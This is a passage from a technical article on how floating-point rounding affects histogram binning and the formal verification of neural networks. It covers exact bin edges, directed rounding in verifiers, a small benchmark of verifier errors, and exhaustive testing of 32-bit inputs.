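Binning involves no rounding when it uses numbers that the computer can represent exactly, such as bytes, other whole numbers, or the running example's edges of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. With four bins from 0 to 1, multiplying a 64-bit reading by 4 is exact, so finding the bin by multiplication always gives the same result as comparing the reading with the edges. The proof over the real numbers then describes the binning step exactly, without extra computation, but a developer who changes the edges of an existing detector has to retrain it.

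Exact bin edges don't correct errors from earlier steps. If a sensor records 0.35 and the program subtracts an offset of 0.1, the result in 64-bit arithmetic is 0.24999999999999997. The reading belongs in the second bin but lands in the first, which raises the score by 1. A file with a true score of 13 would score 14, and its label would change from B to A. Recording the readings as whole hundredths avoids this, because 35 − 10 is exactly 25.

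The same idea can extend into the network. Jia and Rinard describe a scheme where every activation is a multiple of one step size and every weight is a multiple of another, so exact results are multiples of the product of the two step sizes. If the computed result is wrong by less than half that product, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value, whatever order the device used for the operations. Szász and colleagues also discuss fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, as an alternative.

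Histograms suit this approach because the counts are already whole numbers. With whole-number weights, 32-bit floating-point sums are exact if no intermediate total exceeds about 16.8 million. The developer has to train a network under these restrictions, and as of 2020 researchers had studied robust training for such networks much less than for ordinary ones.

### Verifying the floating-point arithmetic

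A verifier can also account for the rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, observes that the vast majority of earlier work on certification and verification assumes exact real arithmetic. The usual alternative is directed rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting range contains the exact value, and also the value the device computes if the analysis covers the operations the device performs.

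In a small experiment reported in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026), Tsao and Talbot ran several verifiers on nine problems from VNN-COMP 2025, with five minutes for each. They turned off the preliminary searches for counterexamples so that the results would depend on the proof methods. The default method of α,β-CROWN declared two networks safe even though other tools found counterexamples for them. PyRAT made the same two errors on a GPU, where it can't control the rounding. On a CPU, it used directed rounding and made no errors, but it settled only one of the nine problems. Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, also made no errors and settled two.

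Nine problems are too few to establish how often the tools fail in general. α,β-CROWN had solved the whole benchmark correctly in the competition, but with settings chosen for that competition, and those settings paired a mixed integer solver with a search for counterexamples. A correct competition result therefore doesn't show that a tool's default proof method handles rounding safely.

Exact solvers, which use fractions instead of floating-point numbers, would remove the verifier's own errors if the steps that translate the network into constraints were also exact. The result would still apply only to a deployed network that computes exactly, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that did so. Modelling the deployed arithmetic bit by bit, as TorchLean can for 32-bit numbers, avoids this mismatch but is slow. The proof then holds for only one order of operations, and Zombori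 and colleagues note that a parallel sum can be computed in exponentially many orders.

Binning alone is manageable because a verifier needs to model only a few operations on one reading, and the same argument covers every other reading. The model must use the bin edges the program stores, so its third inner edge is 0.30000000000000004, not 0.3.

### Testing the code against the model

Testing usually proves nothing about inputs outside the test set, but it can for binning if the bin number never falls as the reading rises. Multiplying by a positive constant and rounding both preserve this property. The tests need to cover the two ends of the range, each inner edge, and the largest floating-point number below each inner edge, which makes 20 tests for ten bins. If the code and the model give the same bin for all of these, they also give the same bin for every reading in between. Someone still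 has to check from the source code that the bin number never falls.

That check is unnecessary for 32-bit readings, because there are only about 1.07 billion such numbers between 0 and 1 and a program can try them all. The code assigns each reading to a bin separately, so if it matches the idealised pipeline on every reading, it also matches on every histogram.

These tests are quick, so a developer can repeat them whenever NumPy, the compiler or the processor changes. They have to run the same code, in the same number format, as the product. NumPy's *test histograms* includes a permanent check of this kind for the rounding of edges in 32-bit data, added after a bug report.

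Testing provides much weaker evidence about the network that follows the preprocessing. The network's output depends on all the features at once, so testing a short list of inputs can't establish how it behaves on the others. The networks that Szász and colleagues built could pass an accuracy test in one environment and behave differently on another device.
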